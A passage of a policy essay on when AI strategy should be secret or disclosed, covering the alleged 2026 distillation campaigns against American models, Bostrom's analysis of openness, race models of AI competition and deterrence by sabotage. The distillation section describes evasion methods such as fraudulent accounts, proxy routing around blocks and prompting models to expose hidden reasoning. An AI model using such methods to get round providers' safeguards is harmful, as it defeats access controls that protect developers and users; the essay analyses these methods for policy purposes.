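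But an advantage in AI doesn't last long. If a lead lasts a few months, an official who wants to keep the secret behind it for ten years needs another reason. The premise also concerns capabilities, while much of an AI strategy, such as who approves a release or what a supplier has promised, gives nobody a military advantage by itself.

### The copying accusations of September 2026

In distillation, a developer sends a "teacher" AI model large numbers of questions and trains a "student" model to produce similar answers. Developers often do this legitimately, to make smaller and cheaper models. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA released an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax,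 StepFun and Z.AI.

The advisory alleges that the companies opened fraudulent accounts, sent requests through resellers that strip out identifying data, and used a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one route, the operators switched automatically to another. They sometimes prompted a model to explain an answer it had already given, to extract reasoning that the provider meant to keep hidden. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

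China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day as groundless and without legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The ministry mostly defended distillation in general and, in Xinhua's account, did not respond to the specific charge about fraudulent accounts and proxies.

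Outsiders can't yet tell who is right about the details. The White House had made a broader accusation in an April memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). When American officials accused Moonshot over Kimi K3, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). The September advisory answered some of this criticism by naming companies, models and methods. But International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published the server logs, account records or training data that would establish the campaigns. There is a fair security reason to withhold the logs, because operators who learn how a provider recognised them can change their behaviour. An independent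 examiner could still be allowed to read the logs and report whether they support the charge.

If the agencies are right, the copiers obtained valuable capabilities without needing any government or company to disclose its strategy. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains that distillation does not necessarily involve the original model's source code or parameters. The copiers needed accounts, so keeping budgets, decision rules or contract clauses secret would not have slowed them down. Better control over access would have, along with secrecy about narrow technical matters, namely the model's hidden reasoning and the provider's detection methods.

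Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards cut the amount of data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. According to International Business Times UK, The Information's sources said that these restrictions pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's defences were looser. None of the three companies had confirmed this. If it happened, Anthropic's defences did less to protect the American lead than to protect Anthropic.

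The second premise is stronger for other kinds of information. An attacker can use an unrepaired flaw directly, and a rival that knows a competitor's future computing capacity can set its own budget accordingly. Incomplete figures can also mislead planners. The advisory says that DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data the company acquired through malicious distillation. If so, investors and governments that treated the figure as the full cost of a near-frontier model underestimated that cost.

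### Eight kinds of information

| Item | Likely harm from publishing it | Benefit of disclosing it | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it | Researchers can study the model in depth | The public, if the risks of release are acceptable. Otherwise, examiners working on secure premises |
| Training methods | Rivals catch up faster | Outsiders can check claims about data and safety | The public for what competitors already know, and regulators for the rest |
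| Security measures | Attackers learn which defences to avoid | Customers and governments can judge the risk of theft | The public for the kinds of protection in place, and auditors for how they work |
| Specific vulnerabilities | Attackers use them before anyone repairs them | Everyone affected can protect themselves | First those who can make repairs, then the public |
| Dangerous-capability results | Attackers learn which model to steal or misuse, and detailed methods can serve as instructions | Society can prepare, and regulators can act | The public for general findings, and government testers for methods |
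| Compute totals | Rivals infer an actor's pace and plans | Outsiders can compare stated aims with spending | The public for past totals or ranges, and regulators for current figures |
| Decision rules | Developers or rivals work to the edge of a threshold | People affected can predict and challenge decisions | The public, apart from thresholds that would expose a secret test |
| Contracts | Some clauses expose tactics or prices | Voters can judge what the parties have allowed | The public for most clauses on use, and legislators for operational ones |

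Disclosure is most dangerous when it gives an adversary something it can use immediately, such as model weights or details of an unpatched vulnerability. Disclosing a compute total or a decision rule is less dangerous because the adversary still has to find a use for the information.

Security agencies argue that facts that are harmless separately can be harmful together, an idea sometimes called the mosaic theory. For example, a compute total, a construction permit and a shipping date might together reveal when a secret training run will start. This is a good reason to check what is already public before releasing something new. But without a limit, the theory would justify withholding almost anything, because any fact might become harmful when combined with others. An official who relies on it should at least be able to tell a judge or a cleared reviewer which other facts matter and what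 an adversary could infer from the combination.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

The third premise is that the harm exceeds the benefit. Bostrom examined a version of this claim for long-term AI development, and his answer depended on the type of information. He considered how disclosing each type would affect two problems. The control problem is how to design AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people or institutions it empowers use it for the common good.

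Bostrom's worry about racing applies mainly to open science and source code. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the leader. Suppose a control method takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a long lead can wait and stay ahead, but one with a short lead would lose first place to a less careful competitor by waiting. The more competitors are close behind, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without safeguards. A leader would face the same difficulty if the safe version of a system ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

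Bostrom found the effects of openness about capabilities to be mixed. People who know what AI can do, and what developers expect next, can prepare for it and put more work into safety where the risks look greatest. A government can also see when it would need to step in, perhaps by nationalising a project. But news of progress might intensify the race, so some actors would inform only selected audiences. Bostrom expected supporters of direct democracy to object that the issues are too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials.

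He favoured openness about goals, plans and governance partly because competitors who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it did not reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially useful for safety work because developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its capabilities, since tests of capabilities give quicker feedback.

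Bostrom's analysis therefore supports keeping code and methods secret late in a close race, but gives little support to secrecy about aims and decision rules. It also counts against the fourth premise, since he pointed out that society can plan better if it knows about projects' plans and capabilities, even without the technical details.

Krakovna (2016), responding in *Clopen AI* to Bostrom's paper soon after it first appeared, wrote that many people are "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create general AI and determine its values. Bostrom agreed that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits, but he thought the political effects of a closer race were probably negative overall for avoiding existential catastrophe. He also saw a problem with starting open and closing later, because a developer that can close whenever it likes has not made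 a credible promise to share. OpenAI's later retreat from openness illustrates this problem.

When Bostrom wrote, most leading developers regularly published their research. Leading American developers now keep much more to themselves, while Chinese companies release powerful open-weight models. Kimi K3's results in July suggest that open releases by followers had not erased the leaders' advantage in cyber operations, but this only partly tests Bostrom's analysis, because he was mainly concerned about leaders giving away their own methods. Distillation complicates the analysis more. If a company can lose capabilities by selling access to a closed model, closing the model gains it less time than his comparison of open and closed development implies. A lead can still be useful for safety, as in Anthropic's reported six-week delay in training its next model, though that is much shorter than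 the six months in Bostrom's example.

### California's case against security through obscurity

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that developers can often disclose more without giving up any security, because the industry has not yet reached the "Pareto frontier", the point beyond which more transparency means less security. AI companies have immature practices and disclose little, so they should be able to improve transparency before the trade-off becomes severe.

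The report proposes that companies publish general information about a model's risks, especially risks that researchers have already demonstrated in other models. Companies should warn those who can fix a specific vulnerability before disclosing it. Whether to publish a trade secret depends on whether competitors already know it. If they do, publishing it does the company little harm. Companies can give more sensitive commercial information to the government if the government can keep it safe.

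Companies could disclose some of their security practices. The report mentions earlier research that lists protections for model weights, such as detecting insider threats and controlling access. It notes that, for several of these protections, outsiders cannot tell whether leading developers use them. A company could confirm that it monitors for insider threats without explaining how.

The report also rejects "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers' ignorance of how a system works. Unlike a stolen password, which a company can change in minutes, a weakness in a system's design remains after somebody discovers it, and hiding the design also stops friendly researchers from finding the weakness first. The report says that experience in computer security strongly suggests obscurity will not work for AI, and that coordinated disclosure of flaws can make people safer. Yet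 some AI companies' terms of service forbid safety research, and researchers who find flaws risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for independent evaluators.

The analogy with computer security is good but imperfect. A software company can usually write a patch for a flaw and send it to its users. The report acknowledges that tricks for defeating one language model's safeguards often work on other developers' models. Many companies may therefore need a warning, and any of them could leak it. A developer also cannot make people update open weights they have already downloaded. These differences are reasons to wait longer before publishing some AI flaws, but not to keep them secret indefinitely. The report is also about companies, so its claim that disclosure often does little harm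 may not hold for military plans.

### Open weights as a national strategy

China's government presents the open release of models as part of its approach to AI. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports a commerce ministry spokesperson's statement that China encourages open sourcing and sharing, and that companies everywhere, including American ones, can use its open models. CNN attributes the models' growing popularity to their low price and to users' ability to customise them and run them outside the cloud. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 and other Chinese models have been making inroads in the United States.

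A country can gain influence if foreign companies build on its models, and free models make it harder for rivals to recover their costs. A country that is behind also has less to lose than the leader by giving weights away, because the leader already has something better. But the release still puts everyone else at risk, since criminals and hostile states can use an open model too. A government that encourages open release has in effect rejected the third premise for weights, or decided that the harm will fall mostly on others.

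The weights cannot settle the dispute between Washington and Beijing over copying. Similar answers from two models do not prove that one developer trained on the other's outputs. Records of the training data could help settle that question, but only Chinese officials' own records or testimony could establish whether they encouraged the practice, ordered it, or merely knew about it.

Lawmakers may treat openness as a partial substitute for transparency. The California report notes that the EU AI Act exempts open models from some transparency obligations unless they pose systemic risk. It also cites the 2024 transparency index, which found open-weight developers more transparent on average, particularly about how they build models. That pattern may not be reliable, since the open-weight developers DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored low in the 2025 edition. A developer can therefore owe the public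 less information because it released its model openly, even though the weights don't contain the missing information.

### Partial disclosure, and how it can fail

The fourth premise is false if some compromise provides most of the benefit without most of the harm. The most general compromise is tiered disclosure, in which officials get a detailed version and the public gets a summary. It works badly if the officials have no time to study the detailed version and the journalists and researchers who would study it can't see it. The California report recommends giving priority to public disclosure in many cases, partly because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm. Tiers can also become a form of favouritism, and smaller developers shut out of the government's testing framework might complain about this.

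Delayed publication suits information that becomes less dangerous with age, such as a vulnerability that developers have repaired or the compute used to train an old model. Choosing the length of the delay is hard because models go out of date within months. After two years, a report on safeguards could be safe to publish but no longer useful. Officials can also keep extending a delay, which would be harder if they had to set a publication date when they first withheld the document and give a new reason for each extension.

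When an organisation redacts a document and states its reasons, people can read everything else and argue about the gaps. State AI laws already allow some redactions of this kind. But "national security" explains little, because it does not identify who could use the information or how. A better explanation would name the type of harm, for example that a passage would help attackers avoid detection. Even an honest redaction can mislead if it removes the exception to a rule and leaves the rule, so someone outside the organisation needs to be able to compare the redacted version with the original.

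Cleared inspectors can make that comparison, or examine a model directly, and then publish a conclusion. Some inspection designs reveal less than others, but inspectors also need independence. If the agency under inspection can withdraw their clearance, or a developer pays them and controls what they may publish, readers have less reason to trust a favourable finding. For outside tests of models, the California report recommends disclosing how much time and access the evaluators had, who paid them, and whether they were free to speak.

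Legislators who attend a classified briefing may have to avoid discussing what it covered, even after a newspaper reports it, while colleagues who did not attend can speak freely. An agency could reduce this problem by giving members an unclassified summary they can quote. Without one, officials may be able to say they informed Congress when they have only kept a few critics from speaking publicly.

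The fourth premise is close to true for model weights and unrepaired vulnerabilities, at least for disclosure to the public. A developer can safely disclose that they exist and how it protects them, but not much more. The premise is false for most decision rules and contracts, because officials can remove a sensitive threshold or tactic and publish the rest.

### Who decides what is secret

The organisation that holds the information usually makes the first decision about secrecy, and its incentives favour withholding. An official may lose a career for releasing something harmful, but will probably face no consequences for withholding something harmless. This leads to over-classification, in which governments classify material that does not need protection. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information forbade officials from classifying anything to conceal lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment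 or restrain competition. But such a rule is hard to enforce if nobody outside the agency can see the document.

Companies have similar incentives. The California report describes how oil companies modelled climate change accurately while telling the public that the science was uncertain. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet playing down the risk, six months after a scientist had warned its private task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". The people whom secrecy would harm could not weigh the benefits and risks of disclosure as the companies could.

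A security framing can also change which institution decides a dispute. International relations scholars call it "securitisation" when an issue is presented as a threat so serious that ordinary political procedures no longer apply. China's commerce ministry made this kind of objection to the September advisory, saying that the United States was tying individual companies' interests to national security by having security agencies issue the accusation.

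The ministry has its own companies to protect, but its objection has some force even if the copying happened. Much of the alleged conduct breaches service agreements, and American companies could try to prove this in court, where the accused could challenge the evidence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property. Officials could impose those penalties without publishing the logs. This framing also draws attention away from why copying a model's answers should be theft if training on other people's books and pictures is not, a question American companies might prefer to avoid. CyberScoop points out that artists, authors and publishers are suing American AI companies over such training.

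A court case can take years, and security agencies may have intelligence that they can't show to a judge without losing the source. If distillation lets a rival catch up in cyber operations, it is a security problem as well as a commercial one. This justifies giving the agencies a role, but not leaving every related decision to them.

In the advisory, the agencies also suggest that AI companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web observes that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Companies have a security reason to hide the signs that trigger this treatment, since distillers who knew them could avoid them. But the agencies have already made the tactic public, so a company would give away little by telling customers whether it uses the tactic, how often an audit found mistakes,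 and how to complain. Regulators would normally ask for this information if a company knowingly sold some customers a worse product for any other reason.

Employees can sometimes expose unjustified secrecy. But the California report notes that many whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, and a company that ignores its own safety policy may not have broken the law. The report suggests that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports about a broader range of risks. Such protection would do more to expose company secrets than classified ones, because an employee who gives classified documents to a newspaper can still face prosecution. Someone outside the agency therefore needs the power to order the release of classified documents. American judges have that power in freedom-of-information cases, such as the lawsuit over the testing framework.

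## Whether rivals are safer when they know more about each other

Officials often keep an AI strategy secret because they assume that anything a rival government learns will make their own country less safe. This is usually true of model weights and unrepaired flaws, but less clearly true of a project's progress and purpose, or of which decisions the armed forces would leave to a machine. A government that can't find out these things has to guess, and it may guess that its rival is further ahead or more hostile than it really is.

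### Bohr's open world

The physicist Niels Bohr argued that countries would be safer from the atomic bomb if they were more open with each other. After escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, he learned of the American-British project to build the bomb, and in 1944 he warned President Roosevelt about a future arms competition "prepared in secrecy". Bohr (1950), *Open Letter to the United Nations*, contains his memoranda and a public appeal.

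Bohr expected any lead in atomic weapons to be temporary, because the weapons would become simpler to produce and other industrial countries would learn how to make them. He therefore wanted an "open world", in which every country's technical projects, including its military preparations, were common knowledge. But he thought governments would hardly consider giving up their secrets without "a compensating guarantee of common security", and in 1945 he added that every major technical enterprise would have to be open to international control. Citing him in favour of one country publishing its plans on its own therefore leaves out most of his proposal.

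Bohr thought the leading country should be the first to offer openness, because it had the most valuable information to share. It also had to do so early, since an invitation from a country with a nearly finished weapon would look like coercion. He believed that even a rejected offer would help, because refusing it would amount to admitting weakness. However, he acknowledged that openness would require bigger changes in some countries than in others. A closed government might refuse because it feared what its own citizens would learn, and such a refusal would tell the other side little about its military plans.

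No government adopted the full proposal, but the Soviet Union came closer in the late 1980s. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), Frank von Hippel credits the physicist Evgeny Velikhov with initiatives that opened Soviet nuclear weapons and missile-defence programmes to international scrutiny between 1986 and 1989, and argues that they helped end the arms race. Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted to end it, though, so the openness was probably a result of better relations as well as a cause.

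### Why hidden information can lead to war

Political scientists have since explained more exactly how ignorance can be dangerous. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because war harms both sides, two rational governments should prefer a settlement to a fight with the same expected result. If each has an even chance of winning a territory worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting, then each expects a war to be worth 30, and both would gain from any division that gives each more than 30. But if each believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each expects 60 from a war, and no division of the territory can satisfy both.

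Fearon argues that rivals don't correct their misjudgments by comparing information because each has an incentive to misrepresent what it privately knows about its strength or willingness to fight. A government may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it to keep a military advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could hardly have explained that estimate to the Russians without revealing its plan of attack.

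Fearon's other main cause of war is a commitment problem. Two governments may agree about all the facts and still fail to settle because one of them would have an incentive to break the agreement later. More information about present capabilities does not solve this.

A government can also frighten its rival without wanting a fight. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) describes how many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could threaten another country's coast, trade and colonies. If that country built ships in response, Britain might take this as proof of hostility.

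Jervis thought inspection could ease this problem when each side is willing to cooperate as long as the other does. Inspectors can relieve immediate fears and warn of new dangers. But even perfect inspection cannot guarantee what a government will want in five years, and it helps less if one side already intends to attack.

### The missile gap

American policy in the late 1950s shows how a false estimate can drive an arms race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts how Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds as early as 1959, and the United States rapidly built its own. When American officials learned in 1961 that they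 had been wrong, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

Khrushchev's exaggeration was a false disclosure. Soviet leaders hoped that the United States would give up if it believed it was far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a credible account of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. That is less certain given that the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it learned that it was ahead. Some of those missiles may have come from programmes that were hard to stop, but learning the truth did not end the build-up.

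### A race between two teams

By contrast, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI in which knowing more about a rival can make a disaster more likely.

Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

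Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and one is behind by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the team behind can do one of two things:

- Let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, and the team behind then gets 1 − *e*, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
- Overtake. To do this, it must reduce its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its expected payoff is then also just below *s* − *D*.

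The team behind therefore gains by overtaking if *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can take precautions up to *D*/*e* without making it worthwhile for the other team to overtake. Taking fewer precautions would add danger without any benefit, so the leader chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1.

With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. The leader can't raise its safety above 0.6 because, in equilibrium, the other team sets its own safety at 0.3, which makes their scores equal. The leader wins ties in the model, but any extra precaution would make the rival win.

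Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the leader's safety. They then average over many possible races by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A larger µ means capability matters more, so a team gains less by cutting corners. They compare this public-information case with one in which each team knows only its own capability and another in which neither team knows any capability, including its own. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

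| Enmity and maximum capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Rivals are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead expects to win half the time anyway, so cutting corners may only make its own victory more dangerous. But governments can't do much with this result. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A company that now tests its own unreleased models knows much more about what it can do, and would have to stop testing to become ignorant again.

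The practical choice is between private and public information, and neither is always safer. When capabilities are private, teams that know they are weak take the most risk, so a dangerous winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from two teams having similar capabilities. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are closely matched. Once µ is large, doubling it cuts the risk to about a quarter under private information, but only to about half under public information.

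### When the better team can lose

In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the outcome probabilistic, which changes the conclusion. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*mL*)), where *L* is its lead in score and *m* is "decisiveness", meaning how reliably a lead produces a win. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins about 57 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and about 95 percent if *m* is 10.

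When decisiveness and enmity are both high, public information is more dangerous than private information, as it often is in the earlier model. This reverses when luck matters more. In the paper's main simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, the reversal comes at about *m* = 6, where a rival with a lead of 0.3 wins roughly 86 percent of races.

Luck affects the two cases differently because different states create the danger. With public information, most of the danger comes from close rivals, who cut corners because a small gain might decide the race. They quickly become more careful if luck makes small gains less valuable. With private information, more of the danger comes from weak states, which know they are weak but not how strong their rival is. These states are slower to add precautions as luck becomes more important.

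The paper therefore recommends openness about capabilities early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more privacy near the end. But officials may not know which stage they are in. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that excitement about language models could make states believe progress was more certain than it was, and they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Many leaders of AI companies now expect it much sooner. If they are right that a decisive advance is close, the model supports secrecy about capabilities more strongly than it did in 2023. If no advance settles the competition and companies keep overtaking one another, neither model describes it well.

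The paper also illustrates its predictions with four historical cases. The missile race was dangerous because the United States wrongly believed it was far behind. Most states have stayed out of the nuclear arms race when it was public knowledge that they were far behind. After Sputnik publicly showed that the Soviet space programme was ahead, the United States sped up its own and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a new race. These cases show the model's mechanisms are plausible, but they were chosen as illustrations and don't test how often each mechanism occurs. The missile race also doesn't fit the model neatly, because states in the model cannot lie about their capabilities.

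### What the models leave out

Both papers study information about capabilities, so their results do not count against disclosing safety practices or aims. If a state promises to share the benefits of AI with the losers of the race, and its rival believes this, the rival's enmity may fall, which makes the race safer in both models. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They also note that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement, an effect their percentages do not include.

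An agreement can change the value of learning who is behind. *The IAEA Solution*, another model of technology competition, considers a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The two states need some idea of their relative positions to negotiate such a pact. Without a pact, the lagging state may take risks to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds, however, that the lagging state will hold back a risky technology until it catches up, provided the two states are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable.

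Disclosing capabilities is therefore most likely to help when the gap between rivals is wide, they are not bitter enemies and the result of the race is still uncertain. It is most likely to do harm when two hostile states learn that they are almost level near a decisive advance. But governments would have to choose a disclosure policy before they knew how wide the gap was. If a state published only when it was comfortably ahead, its rival would soon infer from its silence that the race was close.

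Experts disagree about whether a faster and more open race would be safer, and *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, includes both sides. Kreps fears the long period before a very powerful AI arrives, when governments will be unsure what their rivals have, and thinks a faster, more transparent race might shorten it. Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because companies are already cutting corners on safety and security under commercial pressure. The race models support Brundage more when competitors are close, though they don't cover how long the uncertainty lasts. The collection's editors add that competitive pressure may make rivals less willing to be transparent, which is a harder problem for Kreps's argument.

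### Deterrence by sabotage

In the race models, a state that falls behind can only take more risks or lose, but a real state could also attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to AI and describes commitment problems as especially dangerous. A country about to gain overwhelming power might promise not to abuse it, but its rival could not enforce the promise later. A rival with better information about the leader's progress might then realize that it was running out of time.

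In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states use the threat of sabotage to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. If one state tried, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps through cyberattacks on its training runs or, at worst, strikes on its data centres. Each state would expect this, so none would make the attempt. As Pruet, Makanju and colleagues summarise the reasoning in *AI and International Security* (2026), other states could not accept one state's dominance, or the risk that it would lose control of its AI.

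The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that the threat depends on observing the rival's progress, which may be too hard. A state can't deter a project it fails to detect, and it might attack without cause if it mistakes an ordinary project for a bid for dominance.

Developers spend months using unannounced models, which supports Arnold's objection because a rival may not know that such a model exists. Pruet and colleagues point out that newer models can solve some problems only when given enough computing power to reason about them. A spy who obtained a model and tested it with too little computing power could therefore underestimate what its owner could do with it. The spy would also have to learn whether the owner wanted dominance or something more limited, and no test of the model could show that.

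Defenders of the proposal can reply that deterrence doesn't require precise knowledge. A very large project needs power stations, chips and many staff, so an intelligence service has several ways to notice it. The project's leaders also can't be sure what their rival has seen, and the possibility of discovery may be enough to restrain them. This reply is reasonable for a project that depends on an enormous new data centre, but weaker if the advance comes from a better algorithm running on computers the rival already knew about. Also, a state that attacks whenever it sees a large project will attack some that weren't aimed at dominance.

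The threat of sabotage can also make rivals harder to observe. In the Kreps and colleagues collection, Karl Mueller writes that a state can avoid a preventive attack by protecting or concealing its AI facilities, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rival through measures such as transparency and technology sharing. Concealment protects a data centre from sabotage but removes evidence that might have reassured the rival, while transparency provides that evidence but may show the rival where to strike. The threat of retaliation is weaker when a state may not know who damaged its training run, because a saboteur who expects to remain anonymous has less reason to wait until it is sure that its rival is a threat.

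A second reply is that states threatened with sabotage would have a reason to disclose more, to show that they were not seeking dominance. But this works only if the rival can verify the disclosures, and arms-control inspections of this kind tend to expose military secrets. Each state must also believe that the other would not sabotage a project that wasn't aimed at dominance. Together, the replies make sabotage a plausible deterrent against very large and obvious projects, but they do not answer Arnold's objection for smaller or better-hidden ones.

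How much a state fears losing will depend on what it thinks advanced AI can do to its armed forces. In the same collection, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to give any state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or isolate its computers. Pruet and colleagues are less confident that technology will leave these weapons secure. They ask readers to imagine AI making research on undersea sensors ten times faster, which could make missile submarines much easier to find by 2040.

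If Fearon is right, leaders who understood his argument would have less reason to attack a rival's AI project. Mueller replies that a government may still strike because it wrongly fears a coming breakthrough. Governments could try to correct such fears by discussing the limits of AI with each other. But a navy, for example, may be unable to reveal the most convincing evidence that its submarines are safe.

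### When a promise is worth believing

A government loses almost nothing by telling a rival what it intends to do, so the rival may ignore the statement. Fearon shows this with a model in which one state announces which interests it would fight for, and another then decides how much to demand. If a tough announcement reduced the demand, the first state would make one whether or not it meant it. The second state therefore learns nothing from the announcement, and the risk of war is the same as if the first had made none.

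In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected some "blustering" from St Petersburg. The warning was true, but a bluffing government would have said the same thing, so it had little effect.

A statement is more convincing if making it would hurt a dishonest government more than an honest one. Fearon's examples of costly signals include building weapons, moving troops, signing alliances and making public commitments that voters would punish a leader for breaking. Reputation can also make statements more convincing when governments expect to deal with each other repeatedly. But costly signals can be dangerous, since mobilising an army may show that a government is serious while making war more likely.

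After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved.

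These versions set very different limits. The first would apply to a drone choosing a target in a small skirmish, while the last might require only that a general approve the start of a campaign. "Involved" could mean that a person reviews each strike or that someone presses a button once. AsiaOne's report doesn't quote any agreed text or Chinese official, so a reader cannot tell which version Xi accepted. The account also comes from a finance minister promoting the results of a trip.

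The statement may still have some value. Both governments could sincerely want to avoid a war that a machine starts by mistake, and each would then have a reason to keep the promise if it expected the other to do the same. But a government planning to break the promise would also want its rival to believe it, so the statement alone doesn't show whether either government is sincere. The US administration would face some criticism if it later abandoned its public position, though a vaguer promise would make it easier to deny having broken it.

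Each government could make the position more credible by putting it into binding orders for its own armed forces and publishing them. The orders would define a major operation and specify which decisions a person had to make. In the United States, stricter Pentagon policy might also tighten the weapons clause in OpenAI's contract, unless the contract is tied to today's policies, as OpenAI says it is. Legislators could ask commanders whether they were following the orders. A rival would still struggle to check what happened during an operation, since a missile looks the same whether a person or a machine chose its target.

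Jervis also suggests breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated before risking more. The US-China incident channel could work this way if the two governments use it for minor problems first. A record of kept promises would be better evidence of intent than another summit statement.

### Does race rhetoric describe China's aims?

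Public statements about a rival's intentions can be as misleading as statements about one's own. Leaders often talk about AI as if the winner would take everything. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's 2017 prediction that the leader in AI would rule the world. In the CNBC interview, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

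Officials who say that China is racing to dominate AI are combining three claims: that China wants to lead the world in AI, that it wants enough power to dominate other countries, and that it would accept serious safety risks to be first. China's 2017 AI plan, which sets a goal of world leadership, is good evidence for the first claim. But much of the plan concerns industry, and a country can want the largest AI industry without wanting a decisive weapon.

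Recent events are harder to interpret. Bessent reported a "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, and said that China was trying to build its own chips. A government that expected a decisive breakthrough within a year or two would probably buy the best chips available. The low orders therefore suggest that China is seeking independence from American suppliers over a longer period. But Chinese organisations can also rent chips in overseas data centres, so low orders don't show how much computing power they have. China's support for open-weight models is hard to reconcile with a plan to monopolise AI, though China may support them only because it is behind the leaders.

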